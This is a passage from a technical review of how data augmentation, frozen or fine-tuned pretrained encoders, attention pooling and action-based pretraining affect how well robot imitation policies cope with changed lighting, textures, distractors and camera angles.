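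1. Add 4 pixels to each side of an 84-by-84 image by repeating the pixels at its edge.
2. Cut an 84-by-84 window out of the enlarged image at a random position.

Random cropping shifts the image by up to 4 pixels in either direction along each axis, so each image has 9 × 9 = 81 versions. All of them keep the recorded action, because the shift is like a small camera movement and the arm, cup and table have not moved.

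Behaviour cloning then minimises −log π(a | f(T_δ s)), averaged over the shifts δ, where T_δ s is the image moved by δ. This teaches the policy to choose the same action for every shifted version of the image, which is called translation invariance. The policy can do this by steering from the distance between gripper and cup, since both move together. Steering from the cup's pixel coordinates alone works less well, because a four-pixel shift misplaces the cup by 4 cm if the image spans 84 cm of table.

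### The cloth, the cup and a bright spot

Every shifted copy of an image of a cup on a blue cloth still shows both, with the same colour and texture. To break the link between the cloth and the action, an augmentation has to edit the cloth separately from the cup, as some groups do with large robot datasets. Shifting the image can, however, change how easily the policy extracts each cue.

A hypothetical linear policy reads the pixels directly. Each cue is a square patch whose pixels are all positive when the correct action is left and all negative when it is right. The cloth is 30 pixels wide and the cup 10, both with pixel values of ±1. The third cue is a reflection one pixel wide with a value of ±30, always at the same place in the frame. A cue's strength, which corresponds to a and b in the earlier example, is 1 divided by the size (norm) of the smallest weights that turn the cue into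 the correct output. With random shift, the weights must give that output for all 81 shifted versions.

| Cue | Strength without shift | Strength with shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 30 | 26 |
| Cup | 10 | 6 |
| Bright spot | 30 | 3.3 |

The spot loses most of its strength, because the policy now needs weights on 81 pixels to detect it. The cloth loses little, since most of the pixels it covers stay covered, and its advantage over the cup grows from 3 to 1 to more than 4 to 1. A convolutional encoder applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it can detect a moved spot or cup without extra weights. In practice, then, the spot should weaken less and the cloth's advantage should grow less. The number that de Haan and colleagues printed in the corner of a game screen is a small cue at a fixed position, and later work on causal confusion uses random shift as a baseline.

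Random shifts may help mainly by stabilising early learning, rather than by making the encoder invariant to shifts. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) examined a simulated running task in which the camera follows the body, so tolerance to shifts has no obvious use. Training without shifts made no consistent progress, but switching them off after the first 500,000 steps slightly improved the result. If the early instability is specific to reinforcement learning, the gains in behaviour cloning need another explanation.

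### New tables, lamps and camera angles

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect of cropping separately for different kinds of visual change. Their real robot, a mobile arm with cameras in its head, had to pick up one of six objects, such as a drinks can or a bag of crisps, from a cabinet top. The policy learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations covering 13 skills, all filmed with the head at one angle.

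The tests used coloured lamps, unfamiliar distractors, patterned paper on the cabinet top or on the wall behind it, and a turned robot head. With both crops and colour changes in training, the policy succeeded in 91.7% of trials in the original scene. Its success rate was 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distractors, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with new camera angles. Each rate comes from a few dozen trials, so those near 50% have a standard error of 8 to 10 percentage points.

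The same patterned paper did much more harm on the table than on the wall, where it had little effect. One likely reason is that the demonstrations included many backgrounds but only three tables. A new table texture also surrounds the object where the gripper has to close, so the test cannot show whether the policy failed because it had used the familiar table as a cue or because it could no longer detect the object.

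Xie and colleagues also trained the robot's policy with crops alone, with colour changes alone and with neither. Cropping helped with several kinds of change, most of all new camera angles and new table textures. The gain for camera angles makes sense, because turning a camera mostly shifts the image within the frame. Xie and colleagues call the gain for textures surprising, because cropping doesn't change textures.

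Crops may help simply by making the policy better at finding objects everywhere, which leaves it a larger margin for error when the table changes. The benefit may also come from cropping each frame separately. The policy read six frames at a time, and each frame got its own random window, unlike in *CURL*. Independent windows add jitter between frames, which makes the arm's recent motion a less reliable cue and might make the policy rely more on the objects. The robot's encoder also started from ImageNet weights, so the result may not hold for an encoder trained from scratch.

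In image classifiers, random crops had the opposite effect. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that four networks relied more on texture and less on shape when trained on random crops than when trained on central crops. A likely reason is that a tight crop cuts off an object's outline but leaves its texture. The random crops could be as small as 8% of the picture, and the bias shrank as the minimum size grew. *CURL*'s crops keep about 71% of the picture, so robot crops should cut off outlines much less often.

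### Cropping and pretrained features in simulation

Xie and colleagues built Factor World, a version of the Meta-World tabletop tasks with 11 adjustable factors, to run a more controlled test. They used three tasks (placing a block, moving a block between bins and opening a door) and varied seven factors: lighting, distractors, camera position, table position, and the textures of the object, the table and the background. A scripted expert supplied 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations per task, spread over 5 to 100 training environments. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the success rate in the training environments minus the rate when one factor takes new values.

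The largest gap for any factor fell from 0.4 with five training environments to below 0.1 with 100. For 16 of the 21 pairs of factors, changing both together was as hard as changing the harder one alone, to within 6%. Table textures and camera positions were again harder than lighting, distractors and backgrounds.

The standard policy was a four-layer convolutional network trained from scratch. Varying colours during training helped it handle new textures on the object, table and background. Xie and colleagues also trained policies on R3M and CLIP features, which did well in the training environments but much worse when many of the factors changed. R3M handled new distractors but few other changes. CLIP performed much like the from-scratch network, but did better on new object textures.

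These results agree with R3M's poor performance in Burns and colleagues' comparison. However, Xie and colleagues tested pretrained features and augmentation separately, so their results do not show how R3M or CLIP would perform with shifted or recoloured images. Shortcuts are also of little use to a policy in Factor World, because the object's starting position varies from episode to episode and cannot be predicted from the table's texture.

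### How much a cropped policy still loses

Policies trained with random cropping are still far from robust. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained encoders from scratch with random crops for three types of policy on four simulated manipulation tasks, then added other augmentations to the cropping. The figures below are the crop-only policy's success rate in familiar scenes minus each method's success rate in changed ones, so lower is better.

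| Change | Crop only | Crop and colour changes | Crop and overlay | Crop and guided overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lighting and shadows | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Background and table surface | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Distractors | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Colour changes solve most of the lighting problem but almost none of the background problem. Overlay, which blends each training image with an unrelated picture, helps with everything. Every policy had crops, so the experiment doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' finding that crops help with new tables, but it shows how much performance the policies still lose with them.

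The guided version of overlay, which Zhuang and colleagues call RoboSaGA, computes which pixels most affect the encoder's output, keeps those largely intact and covers the rest more heavily. This works well when the encoder already depends on the right parts of the image. If the encoder depended on the blue cloth, RoboSaGA would preserve the cloth and cover its surroundings, which could reinforce the shortcut. Plain overlay doesn't favor the pixels the encoder depends on, but it fades the cloth and the cup together, so they remain correlated.

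### Random shift against frozen encoders

In Parisi and colleagues' study, the network trained from scratch did worse than every pretrained encoder, but it was trained without augmentation. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) used the same set-up and demonstrations but added random shift augmentation to that network's training. They compared it with the frozen encoders R3M, MVP and PVR, the last of which is the multi-layer encoder from Parisi and colleagues' study.

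Random shifts raised the from-scratch network's success rate from 22.0% to 74.8% on a simulated robot hand turning a pen, compared with 81.3% for the best frozen encoder. When the hand had to carry a ball to a target, they raised it from 16.9% to 51.4%, compared with 47.5%. On a real arm picking up a block, the from-scratch network succeeded in 25% of trials without shifts and 55% with them, compared with 35% for the best frozen encoder, though each result came from only two training runs. Hansen and colleagues chose the best of the three frozen encoders separately for each task, which favors pretraining in these comparisons. In DMControl, a set of simple simulated control tasks, the from-scratch network generally did better with 100 demonstrations per task, while the frozen encoders did slightly better with 10.

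They also unfroze the pretrained encoders and trained them along with the policy. The table gives average success on the two hand tasks.

| Encoder | Frozen, no shift | Trained with the policy, no shift | Trained with the policy, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| MVP | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| R3M | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| From scratch | not tested | 19.4% | 63.1% |

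Unfreezing alone lowered success for all three pretrained encoders. Adding image shifts then raised their success by 12 to 25 points and the from-scratch network's by 44. R3M with shifts had the highest success, so its pretraining seems useful once the encoder can adapt, although R3M is also a much larger network than the from-scratch one. The experiments did not include a frozen encoder with shifted images, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between 64.0% and 80.5% comes from unfreezing R3M and how much from the shifts.

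Random shifts slow training with a frozen encoder, which gives experimenters a reason to leave them out. Hansen and colleagues computed each image's frozen features once and stored them, which cut a training step on the hand tasks from 0.263 seconds to 0.003. A random shift produces a new image every time, so the encoder has to run again and most of that speedup is lost.

To test the effect of changes in appearance, Hansen and colleagues trained on four DMControl tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, then randomised all the colours or replaced the background with moving video. The from-scratch network, trained with shifts and colour changes, scored a normalised reward of 53.1 under new colours and 33.0 under video. With overlay instead of colour changes, it scored 39.3 and 46.6. The best frozen encoder scored 37.2 and 9.2.

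This comparison favours the from-scratch network, which had trained on altered colours. R3M and MVP had no colour changes even in pretraining, and they were no more robust than a from-scratch network trained with shifts alone. PVR had colour changes in pretraining and did better, which fits the pattern among Burns and colleagues' encoders. Hansen and colleagues also tried colour changes while training the policy on frozen features and found this ineffective, although their conclusion recommends strong augmentation in both pretraining and policy training. The failure is plausible because the altered images can only train the layers after the frozen encoder. If the encoder's features mix colour with position, those layers may be unable to separate them.

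Hansen and colleagues also state that fine-tuned encoders (pretrained encoders that keep training with the policy) are more robust to visual change than frozen ones. However, all their fine-tuning results come from the hand tasks without visual changes.

### What freezing costs in familiar scenes

Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, gave every encoder the same random crop, which removed one source of unfairness. They compared four frozen pretrained encoders with a ResNet-18 trained end to end, from random weights and together with the policy. They tested each encoder with four types of policy on four simulated tasks, using 200 demonstrations per task.

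The end-to-end encoder averaged about 86% across four tasks. The score was the success rate on three tasks and the share of the target covered on the fourth, pushing a T-shaped block into place. The frozen encoders averaged 64% for ImageNet, 57% for R3M, 53% for MVP and 15% for VIP. Wang and colleagues report an average gap of 42%, but the means in their results table give a gap of about 39 percentage points, or 45% of the end-to-end score. Without VIP, the gap is about 28 points.

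They attribute the gap to the encoder's role in deciding what to do. To test this, they chose pairs of tasks with the same objects in view but different actions. They trained an encoder on one task, froze it and trained a new policy on top of it for the other task. In a real pick-and-place task, success fell from 100% to zero with one type of policy and from 70% to zero with another. A simulated nut-assembly task showed smaller drops, from 54% to 35% and from 35% to 5%. An encoder trained to reach for a tin responded mostly to the tin, and one trained on the same scenes to reach for a mug responded mostly to mugs.

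An encoder trained with the policy therefore drops information its task doesn't need. That could remove some spurious features, but not those of a cloth that predicts the recorded action as well as the cup does.

The benchmark doesn't rule out other explanations for the gap. The end-to-end network's last layer gives the image location where each feature is strongest, which suits reaching and grasping, while the frozen encoders kept their original design. Wang and colleagues also had no fine-tuned version of the pretrained encoders, so they couldn't separate the effect of freezing from that of pretraining on other data.

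Two later studies include that version. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, changed only the encoder of a small policy, a small vision transformer. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials with fine-tuned DINOv2 weights, 77.2% with the same weights frozen and 78.1% when the transformer started from random weights. Pretraining therefore helped only when the weights were fine-tuned. Each figure comes from one training run, and the test scenes follow the same distribution as the demonstrations.

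Egbe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy*, compared all three versions of two encoders, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and a small transformer with weights from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Averaged over four tasks, the ResNet scored 0.92 from scratch, 0.58 frozen and 0.92 fine-tuned. The transformer scored 0.67, 0.62 and 0.91. Pretraining made up for the transformer's difficulty in learning from few demonstrations but did not improve the ResNet's score. The published settings specify only ten test episodes, so a difference of 0.1 on one task can come from a single episode. Egbe and colleagues also credit DINOv3 with better robustness, but they tested only in familiar scenes.

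Smaller comparisons found similar results for in-domain success. In *H3DP* (2025), swapping a policy's standard encoder for DINOv2 raised average success on six Meta-World tasks from 58.0% to 63.8%. *H3DP*'s own policy reached 84.0% with a far smaller encoder. In *ViBe* (2026), a humanoid robot turned a cube more reliably with any of three pretrained encoders than with a convolutional network trained from scratch.

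The claim that a network trained from scratch with random shift can match frozen encoders in familiar scenes has therefore held up, at least with a few hundred demonstrations. The claim doesn't extend to fine-tuned encoders, which matched or beat from-scratch ones in both newer three-way comparisons.

### Changed scenes since 2025

Hansen and colleagues' result for changed scenes has held up less well, because it covered only three encoders. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested reinforcement learning agents at three levels of changed appearance. Image augmentation gave no reliable gain. Agents succeeded in 52% of trials at the first level with or without it, and at the second level in 35% with it and 29% without it. Frozen DINOv2 features raised success to 72%, 65% and 66% at the three levels. But at the first level, a frozen masked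 autoencoder reached at most 35%, and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden image regions, at most 47%. The choice of frozen encoder mattered more than whether the agent used one, as in Burns and colleagues' tests of imitation policies.

Augmentation still matters for large policies that start from pretrained weights. *REKI* (2026) fine-tuned such a policy to follow written instructions and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. Without random crops and colour changes during fine-tuning, the policy scored 23.6 percentage points lower when the camera had moved. That fits Xie and colleagues' result for camera angles, but *REKI* removed both augmentations together, so its result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

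Chen and colleagues suggest that their encoder also makes the policy robust. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator of two-armed tasks, their policy scored 75.8% in plain scenes and 73.4% in randomised ones, while two older policies without large-scale pretraining fell from nearly 30% to below 2%. However, the training data for Chen's policy included 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes, so those scenes were not new to it. The older policies' scores came from other publications.

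### A fair comparison

The main imitation studies each lack something that another one has:

| Study | Same cropping for every encoder | Pretrained encoder both frozen and fine-tuned | Scenes with a new appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, simulation | No | No | Yes |
| Hansen and colleagues | No | Yes, in familiar scenes | Yes, frozen only |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Frozen only | No |
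| Chen and colleagues | Same training recipe | Yes | No |

A fair experiment would use one encoder architecture throughout, with pretrained or random initial weights, and either frozen or trained with the policy. Combining these four versions with three augmentation settings (none, random shift, and random shift with colour changes) gives 12 policies per task. The frozen encoder with random weights would show how much the later layers can achieve without a trained encoder. Testing all 12 policies in both familiar and changed scenes would show whether an encoder makes the policy less sensitive to the change or only gives it a higher score to begin with.

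To measure shortcuts, the experimenters would also have to move the cloth away from the cup. Random shift should help little in that test. Colour changes may not help much either if they recolour the whole image, because the cloth's outline still marks the correct side in the training images. If the arm reached for the cup more often with a pretrained encoder than with a randomly initialised one under the same augmentation, the pretrained features would be the likely reason. Also testing the fine-tuned encoder would show whether that preference survives further training on demonstrations in which the cloth always marks the correct side.

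## Choosing which image patches the policy reads

A frozen encoder can supply a feature vector for every patch of an image, but many policies read only one vector for the whole image. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* that this global vector accounts for much of the fragility of frozen encoders. In their view, the patch features already contain the information the policy needs, but the global vector mixes this information with large, irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the tabletop, and the policy overfits to those parts.

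A policy can overfit in this way without learning a shortcut. The tabletop looks the same in all the demonstrations for a task, so its texture cannot predict the next action. But suppose one number in the global vector, c, depends on the texture, and the policy adds w·c to its action. While c is constant, this term is a fixed offset, and the policy can fit the demonstrations equally well with or without it. A new tabletop changes c, which shifts every action by w times the change.

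### One query over the patches

Their remedy, attentive feature aggregation (AFA), is a small trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the policy. It works in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into patch vectors, which form the rows of a matrix F. For a ResNet, the rows come from its last feature map.
2. Two trainable matrices, W_K and W_V, turn each row into a key and a value.
3. A trainable vector q, the query, forms a dot product with every key. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, gives each patch a score.
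4. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The policy reads the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

AFA(q, F) = softmax( q · (F W_K)ᵀ / √d_k ) · F W_V

The query is the same for every image, so the weights change only when the patch features do. The layer has several heads, each of which weights the patches separately and handles 64 of the feature dimensions. (Slot attention, by contrast, has several vectors compete for the patches.)

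Here is a hypothetical example with one attention head, d_k = 4 and three patches. The first number in each value vector gives which side the cup is on, and the second depends on surface colour.

| Patch | Dot product | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 10 | 5 | 0.976 | (1, 0) |
| Tabletop | 2 | 1 | 0.018 | (0, 2) |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | (0, 1) |

The policy reads about (0.98, 0.04), whereas a plain average of the three values would be (0.33, 1.00). If a new tabletop changes the 2 to a 6, the second number rises by only 0.07 with AFA but by 1.33 with the plain average. AFA protects the policy this way only if the new tabletop still scores low. If the tabletop's key matched the query as well as the cup's does, the cup's weight would drop to about 0.5.

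Training has to find a query that favours the cup. Let α be a patch's weight, v its value, z the weighted sum of all the patches' values, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's score is then α g·(v − z), so a training step tends to raise the score if moving z toward v would lower the loss. A patch of bare wall contains nothing useful, and giving it weight dilutes the cup's contribution to z, so its score tends to fall.

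### Fourteen encoders, ten tasks

Tsagkas and colleagues tested seven ResNets and seven vision transformers on ten Meta-World tasks, with 25 scripted demonstrations per task. They kept each encoder frozen and used a four-layer network as the policy. They trained every policy with five random seeds and averaged the middle half of the results.

The policy also received an encoding of how many steps had passed. Frozen features barely differ between an arm coming down to grasp a box and the same arm going back up, so without the step count the policy had to map nearly identical inputs to opposite actions. The step count raised success on most tasks, but it also predicts the expert's action without causing it, and could mislead a policy that has fallen behind schedule. Policies with and without AFA both received the step count, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

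The perturbed scenes changed either the tabletop texture or the brightness, position and direction of the lights. Some of the 30 textures had vivid patterns such as flowers or numbers. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), a later paper by the same group, compares AFA with the global vector and two other ways of combining local features. In familiar scenes, AFA raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. In perturbed scenes, it was the best of the four methods for 11 of the 14 encoders, and it roughly tripled success for several, including VIP and the masked autoencoder.

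In the group's charts, every encoder averages below about 50% success in perturbed scenes, with or without AFA. A success rate that tripled to less than 50% must have started below about 17%, so policies that were very fragile without AFA are still moderately fragile with it.

AFA did not help CLIP or the vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which both did best with their global vector. The group's explanation is that these two learned from a single target for the whole image, while other encoders also had training signals for individual patches. With R3M, another pooling method did slightly better than AFA. AFA improved drawer opening only a little, perhaps because the handle is large and the gripper never has to close.

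Encoders pretrained with some patches hidden gained most: the masked autoencoder, VC-1 (a similar model for robots), iBOT and DINOv2. This complicates the ranking of encoders under shift, where masked autoencoders did badly. Their training loss is computed on the reconstructed patches and not directly on the class token, so a policy that reads only that token may miss much of what the encoder has learned.

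AFA adds about 1.5 million parameters to a policy of about 0.5 million. To check whether the extra parameters explained AFA's gain, Tsagkas and colleagues trained a deeper policy of matching size on the global vector. It did not reproduce the gain, but they ran this control on only two tasks.

The two other pooling methods are a better control because they also use local features. Spatial softmax computes the average image position at which each feature channel is active. It did slightly better than AFA in familiar scenes, but in perturbed scenes it did worse than even the global vector for all but three encoders. TokenLearner, which uses a small convolutional network to weight each image location, did poorly in both kinds of scene. Local features are therefore not enough to produce the gain, and how the policy combines them matters.

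Tsagkas and colleagues present AFA as an alternative to augmenting the dataset, which they consider too expensive for real robots because of the working hours required. This is true of filming new scenes, but recolouring or cropping existing images takes only computing time.

### Pushing a cube

The group also tested AFA on a real KUKA arm that pushed a cube into an outline on a table. They trained one policy with AFA and one without on the same 20 demonstrations, using frozen DINO features.

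| Scene | Global vector | AFA |
|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Distractors near the goal | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New lighting | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Altered cube | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The distractors included stuffed toys and groceries, and the altered cube had an emergency button on top that hid some of its coloured tape. The difference between eight successes in eight trials and none in eight is very unlikely to be due to chance in the individual trials (p ≈ 0.0002, Fisher's exact test). But the trials cover only two trained policies, and another training run could have given different results. The toys and groceries were absent from the demonstrations, so these are appearance-shift tests, like the ones in simulation.

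### Where the attention falls

The group looked for properties of attention that predict success in perturbed scenes. They used a segmentation model to outline the robot and the objects it had to handle in the demonstrations, then measured how much of each vision transformer's attention fell on them. Across the seven transformers, each with and without AFA, this share correlated with success at r = 0.81. The entropy of the attention, which measures how widely it is spread, correlated with success at r = −0.87.

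The share of attention on relevant objects is closer to what a policy needs than Burns and colleagues' segmentation score, which counts coverage of any labelled object. The evidence is still limited, because the correlation for the seven global-vector policies alone is 0.63, below the about 0.75 that seven points need for significance at the 5% level. The measure also requires someone to decide which objects are relevant. The shares range from roughly 10% to 40%, so even with AFA most attention falls elsewhere.

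According to the project page for *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (AFA), the masked autoencoder with AFA still gives weight to patches containing the robot's shadow. The shadow moves with the arm, so in the demonstrations the shadow's position predicts the arm's position and next movement. Moving a lamp breaks that relationship, so the lighting test partly tests how the policy performs when a correlation from the demonstrations no longer holds. However, moving the lamp also changes the colour and brightness of almost everything in view, so the success rates cannot show how much harm the misleading shadow does.

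### A query trained on the same demonstrations

The most serious objection to AFA is that the query learns from the same recordings as the policy. If a spurious patch predicts the action perfectly, the loss does not penalize the query for attending to it. Tsagkas and colleagues did not test for this by planting such a cue and then moving it. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a robot learns to find a cup by its position relative to a bowl and can fail when that arrangement changes.

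AFA could even give more weight to the spurious patches. In a hypothetical image, the cup covers 4 patches and the blue cloth under it covers 36. The values of all 40 patches indicate the correct side equally well. The query starts at zero, so every patch has the same weight, and the keys of the cup, the cloth and the background have the same length and are at right angles to one another. By the gradient formula above, each of the 40 patches moves the query towards its own key by the same amount. The cloth has nine times as many patches, so its score rises nine times as fast as the cup's at first. Softmax then magnifies this difference, because a patch with a higher weight also gets a larger gradient.

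Adding new lamps and stuffed toys might not reveal that such a policy relies on the cloth, but moving the cloth away from the cup would. A global vector might have kept more information about the cup.

Heatmaps can't rule out a shortcut of this kind, since a patch vector also contains information from outside its patch. Every layer of a vision transformer mixes information between patches. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a position in the last stage of a ResNet-18 can draw on an area 435 pixels wide, much wider than the paper's 76-pixel-wide input images. So even if a query attends only to the cup, its output may still contain information about the cloth's position.

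### Later tests of learned attention

Wang and colleagues also tested AFA on six simulated tasks from the MimicGen benchmark, with 100 demonstrations each. Success was close to zero with the encoder frozen, as in the original design, so they trained it along with the policy. This raised AFA's success rate to 36.0%, compared with 35.7% for spatial softmax and 30.9% for average pooling. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and did not try a frozen masked autoencoder, the type of encoder that gained most in the original study. They measured success with few demonstrations rather than under changed lighting or textures, so they did not test AFA's robustness gains. Their results do suggest that frozen patch features don't always contain enough information for the task.

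Wang and colleagues' own method, FocusPool, achieved an average success rate of 52.7%. It adjusts the query to the robot's current pose, refines it over several rounds and reads an earlier stage of the network, where features are more local. They recognise a version of the objection to AFA, which is that attention may settle early in training on a spurious location that happens to predict the action, and further training can reinforce it. For the first 5,000 steps, they add a weak penalty that pulls attention towards the gripper's next key position in the demonstration. Without this penalty, average success fell to 46.2%.

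In the cup example, this penalty would favour patches near the point where the gripper closes, which may help separate a small cup from a large cloth. But the penalty fades to zero, and the cloth would remain just as predictive afterwards. The same penalty lowered AFA's success from 36.0% to 33.3%.

Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) came closer to a correlation-breaking test in *What Matters, When?*. They tested ACT, a policy that reads image features through cross-attention, on two simulated tasks that involve putting an object into a container. Trained on 100 demonstrations in clean scenes, ACT succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of clean trials. Success fell to 39.5% and 14.0% when they added other objects and containers, some of which matched the right ones in colour or shape and some in neither.

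Most errors came from choosing the wrong object. With three extra objects of the target's colour in the second task, the robot chose the right object in only 39.2% of trials. When it did, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. The demonstrations showed only one candidate object, so colour alone was enough to find it, and training did not require the attention to use shape as well.

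Chavan and colleagues then pasted artificial competitors into the training images, which raised success to 100.0% and 64.0%. Their full method also trains one attention head to focus on the correct object or container instead of the pasted ones, and supplies cropped pictures of the targets. It reached 94.5% and 88.5%. On a real UR3e arm with competitors present, it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on the first task and 12 of 20 on the second, while standard ACT failed every time.

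The pasted competitors make chance features of appearance less reliable as cues. They helped even without explicit information about which object was the target, which only the full method supplies, through the cropped pictures. *GABRIL* uses human gaze to guide the policy, while *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) tries to learn which of ACT's image features matter. The latter reports better generalisation than standard ACT, but the encoder produces 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, far too many to test every combination.

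Ignoring distractors was also not enough for accurate placement. In the second task, competitors changed ACT's internal state less when it had trained only with pasted competitors than when it had trained with the full method. But the version trained only with pasted competitors placed just 66.3% of the objects it lifted in the correct container, compared with 100.0% for the version trained with the full method. The full method also led ACT's internal state to separate left and right containers more clearly.

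## Encoders trained on robot data and robot actions

A policy trained on a few dozen recordings cannot separate a cup from the cloth it always stands on. An encoder might learn the difference earlier, from recordings of people or robots handling thousands of objects in many places. But the large pretrained encoders discussed so far learned without actions. Their objectives, such as filling in hidden patches or matching altered versions of the same photograph, don't depend on which parts of the image matter for movement.

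Action-based pretraining relies on the hypothesis that an encoder trained to predict or match actions will keep the features that matter for acting and drop the rest. If x is the image and a is the action that followed it, the encoder needs only the features that change p(a | x). A wall that appears behind every kind of movement doesn't change this distribution. An encoder trained on one task can also drop features that a second task needs, as Wang and colleagues found when they reused encoders. Pretraining on many tasks should reduce that problem.

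### Matching images to hand movements

Robot recordings include actions but are scarce, so *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses video of human hands as a substitute. Its encoder, CAIP, learned from 32,129 hours of recordings, all first-person video of people handling objects except for 88 hours from a humanoid robot. The paper defines an action as the movement of 42 points, 21 on each hand, over the next 64 frames, or about two seconds. For most of the video, software estimated the hand positions from the images.

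Training works as follows:

1. A vision transformer turns an image into 256 patch vectors, and a text encoder turns the written instruction for the clip into token vectors. Both start from the weights of SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with captions, as CLIP did.
2. The text tokens attend to the patches, and a trainable query combines the results into one vector of length 1, z_i^img.
3. A small transformer turns a hand movement into another vector of length 1, z_j^act.
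4. The dot product of the two vectors gives a matching score, ℓ_ij = t · ⟨z_i^img, z_j^act⟩ + b, where t and b are trainable numbers.

The loss over a batch of B images and their movements is

L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_j log σ(y_ij · ℓ_ij)

Here σ is the logistic function, and y_ij is +1 if image i and movement j belong together and −1 otherwise. With B = 32,768, each image has one correct movement and 32,767 wrong ones.

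The score that minimises this loss follows from how often each pair occurs. A movement a appears as the correct match for image x in proportion to p(a | x), and as a wrong match in proportion to (B − 1) · p(a). The ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio:

ℓ = log [ p(a | x) / p(a) ] − log(B − 1)

An image feature therefore helps only if it helps predict movement. Because the vectors have length 1, anything in z_i^img unrelated to movement also weakens the match.

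However, Sharma and colleagues freeze the encoder and give the policy its patch vectors instead of z_i^img. When the encoder's training began, these vectors contained everything SigLIP 2 had encoded, and the loss affects them only through the pooling step, which can ignore a feature without removing it from the vectors. So even perfect training wouldn't guarantee that the policy's input omits the background.

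Sharma and colleagues also tried training the encoder to predict the hand movements directly. The loss stopped improving early, and the features were not useful.

### Brighter light, dimmer light and two added objects

Sharma and colleagues tested nine frozen encoders on a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. They trained a policy on each encoder with 200 demonstrations per task (150 for pouring) and ran 12 trials per task. Across six tasks, CAIP averaged 76.0%, compared with 43.4% for SigLIP 2, 42.0% for both DINOv2 and MVP, and 17.4% for R3M.

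They then changed the scene for three of the tasks, comparing CAIP only with MVP and the vision encoder from Qwen3.5, a language model that also accepts images. They made the lighting brighter with an extra bulb, which cast shadows across the workspace, or dimmer by turning down the usual lights. The distractors were a red book and a multicoloured toy tower, and their positions varied between trials. Each task result in the table comes from 12 trials, and each average from 36.

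| Task | Encoder | Original | Brighter | Dimmer | Two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on lamp | CAIP | 75% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 8% | 0% | 17% | 8% |
| | MVP | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Dispense soap | CAIP | 100% | 94% | 75% | 85% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 73% | 58% | 56% | 60% |
| | MVP | 94% | 8% | 40% | 13% |
| Fold shorts | CAIP | 69% | 35% | 21% | 40% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 27% | 8% | 0% | 17% |
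| | MVP | 54% | 8% | 4% | 17% |
| Average | CAIP | 81% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 36% | 22% | 24% | 28% |
| | MVP | 52% | 6% | 17% | 10% |

In the soap and shorts scores, an intermediate step counts as a quarter of a success. MVP's 8% on the soap task in brighter light could therefore mean one success in 12 trials, or four trials in which the robot only lifted the dispenser and held it over the bowl.

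CAIP had the highest average in every condition, but Qwen3.5 kept more of its original score in dimmer light and with distractors. CAIP kept 63% in brighter light, 53% in dimmer light and 65% with distractors, while Qwen3.5 kept 62%, 67% and 79%. Much of CAIP's lead in the changed scenes already existed in the original scene. Sharma and colleagues attribute Qwen3.5's smaller relative losses to its low starting score, which left it less to lose. They also write that CAIP degraded far less than MVP, but in dimmer light CAIP lost 38 percentage points and MVP lost 35. CAIP's lead over Qwen3.5 in dimmer light was 19 points, with a standard error of up to 11.

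MVP is also a weak baseline for a robustness test because it did poorly in the comparison by Burns and colleagues. The policy here used only MVP's class token, which Sharma and colleagues chose because it worked best for MVP in their own comparison. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 would have been more informative baselines, but neither was in the changed-scene test.

CAIP's pretraining used mild cropping and no colour changes, so any resistance to new lighting must come from the variety of lighting in the training videos or from CAIP's initial SigLIP 2 weights.

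### Whether the actions made the difference

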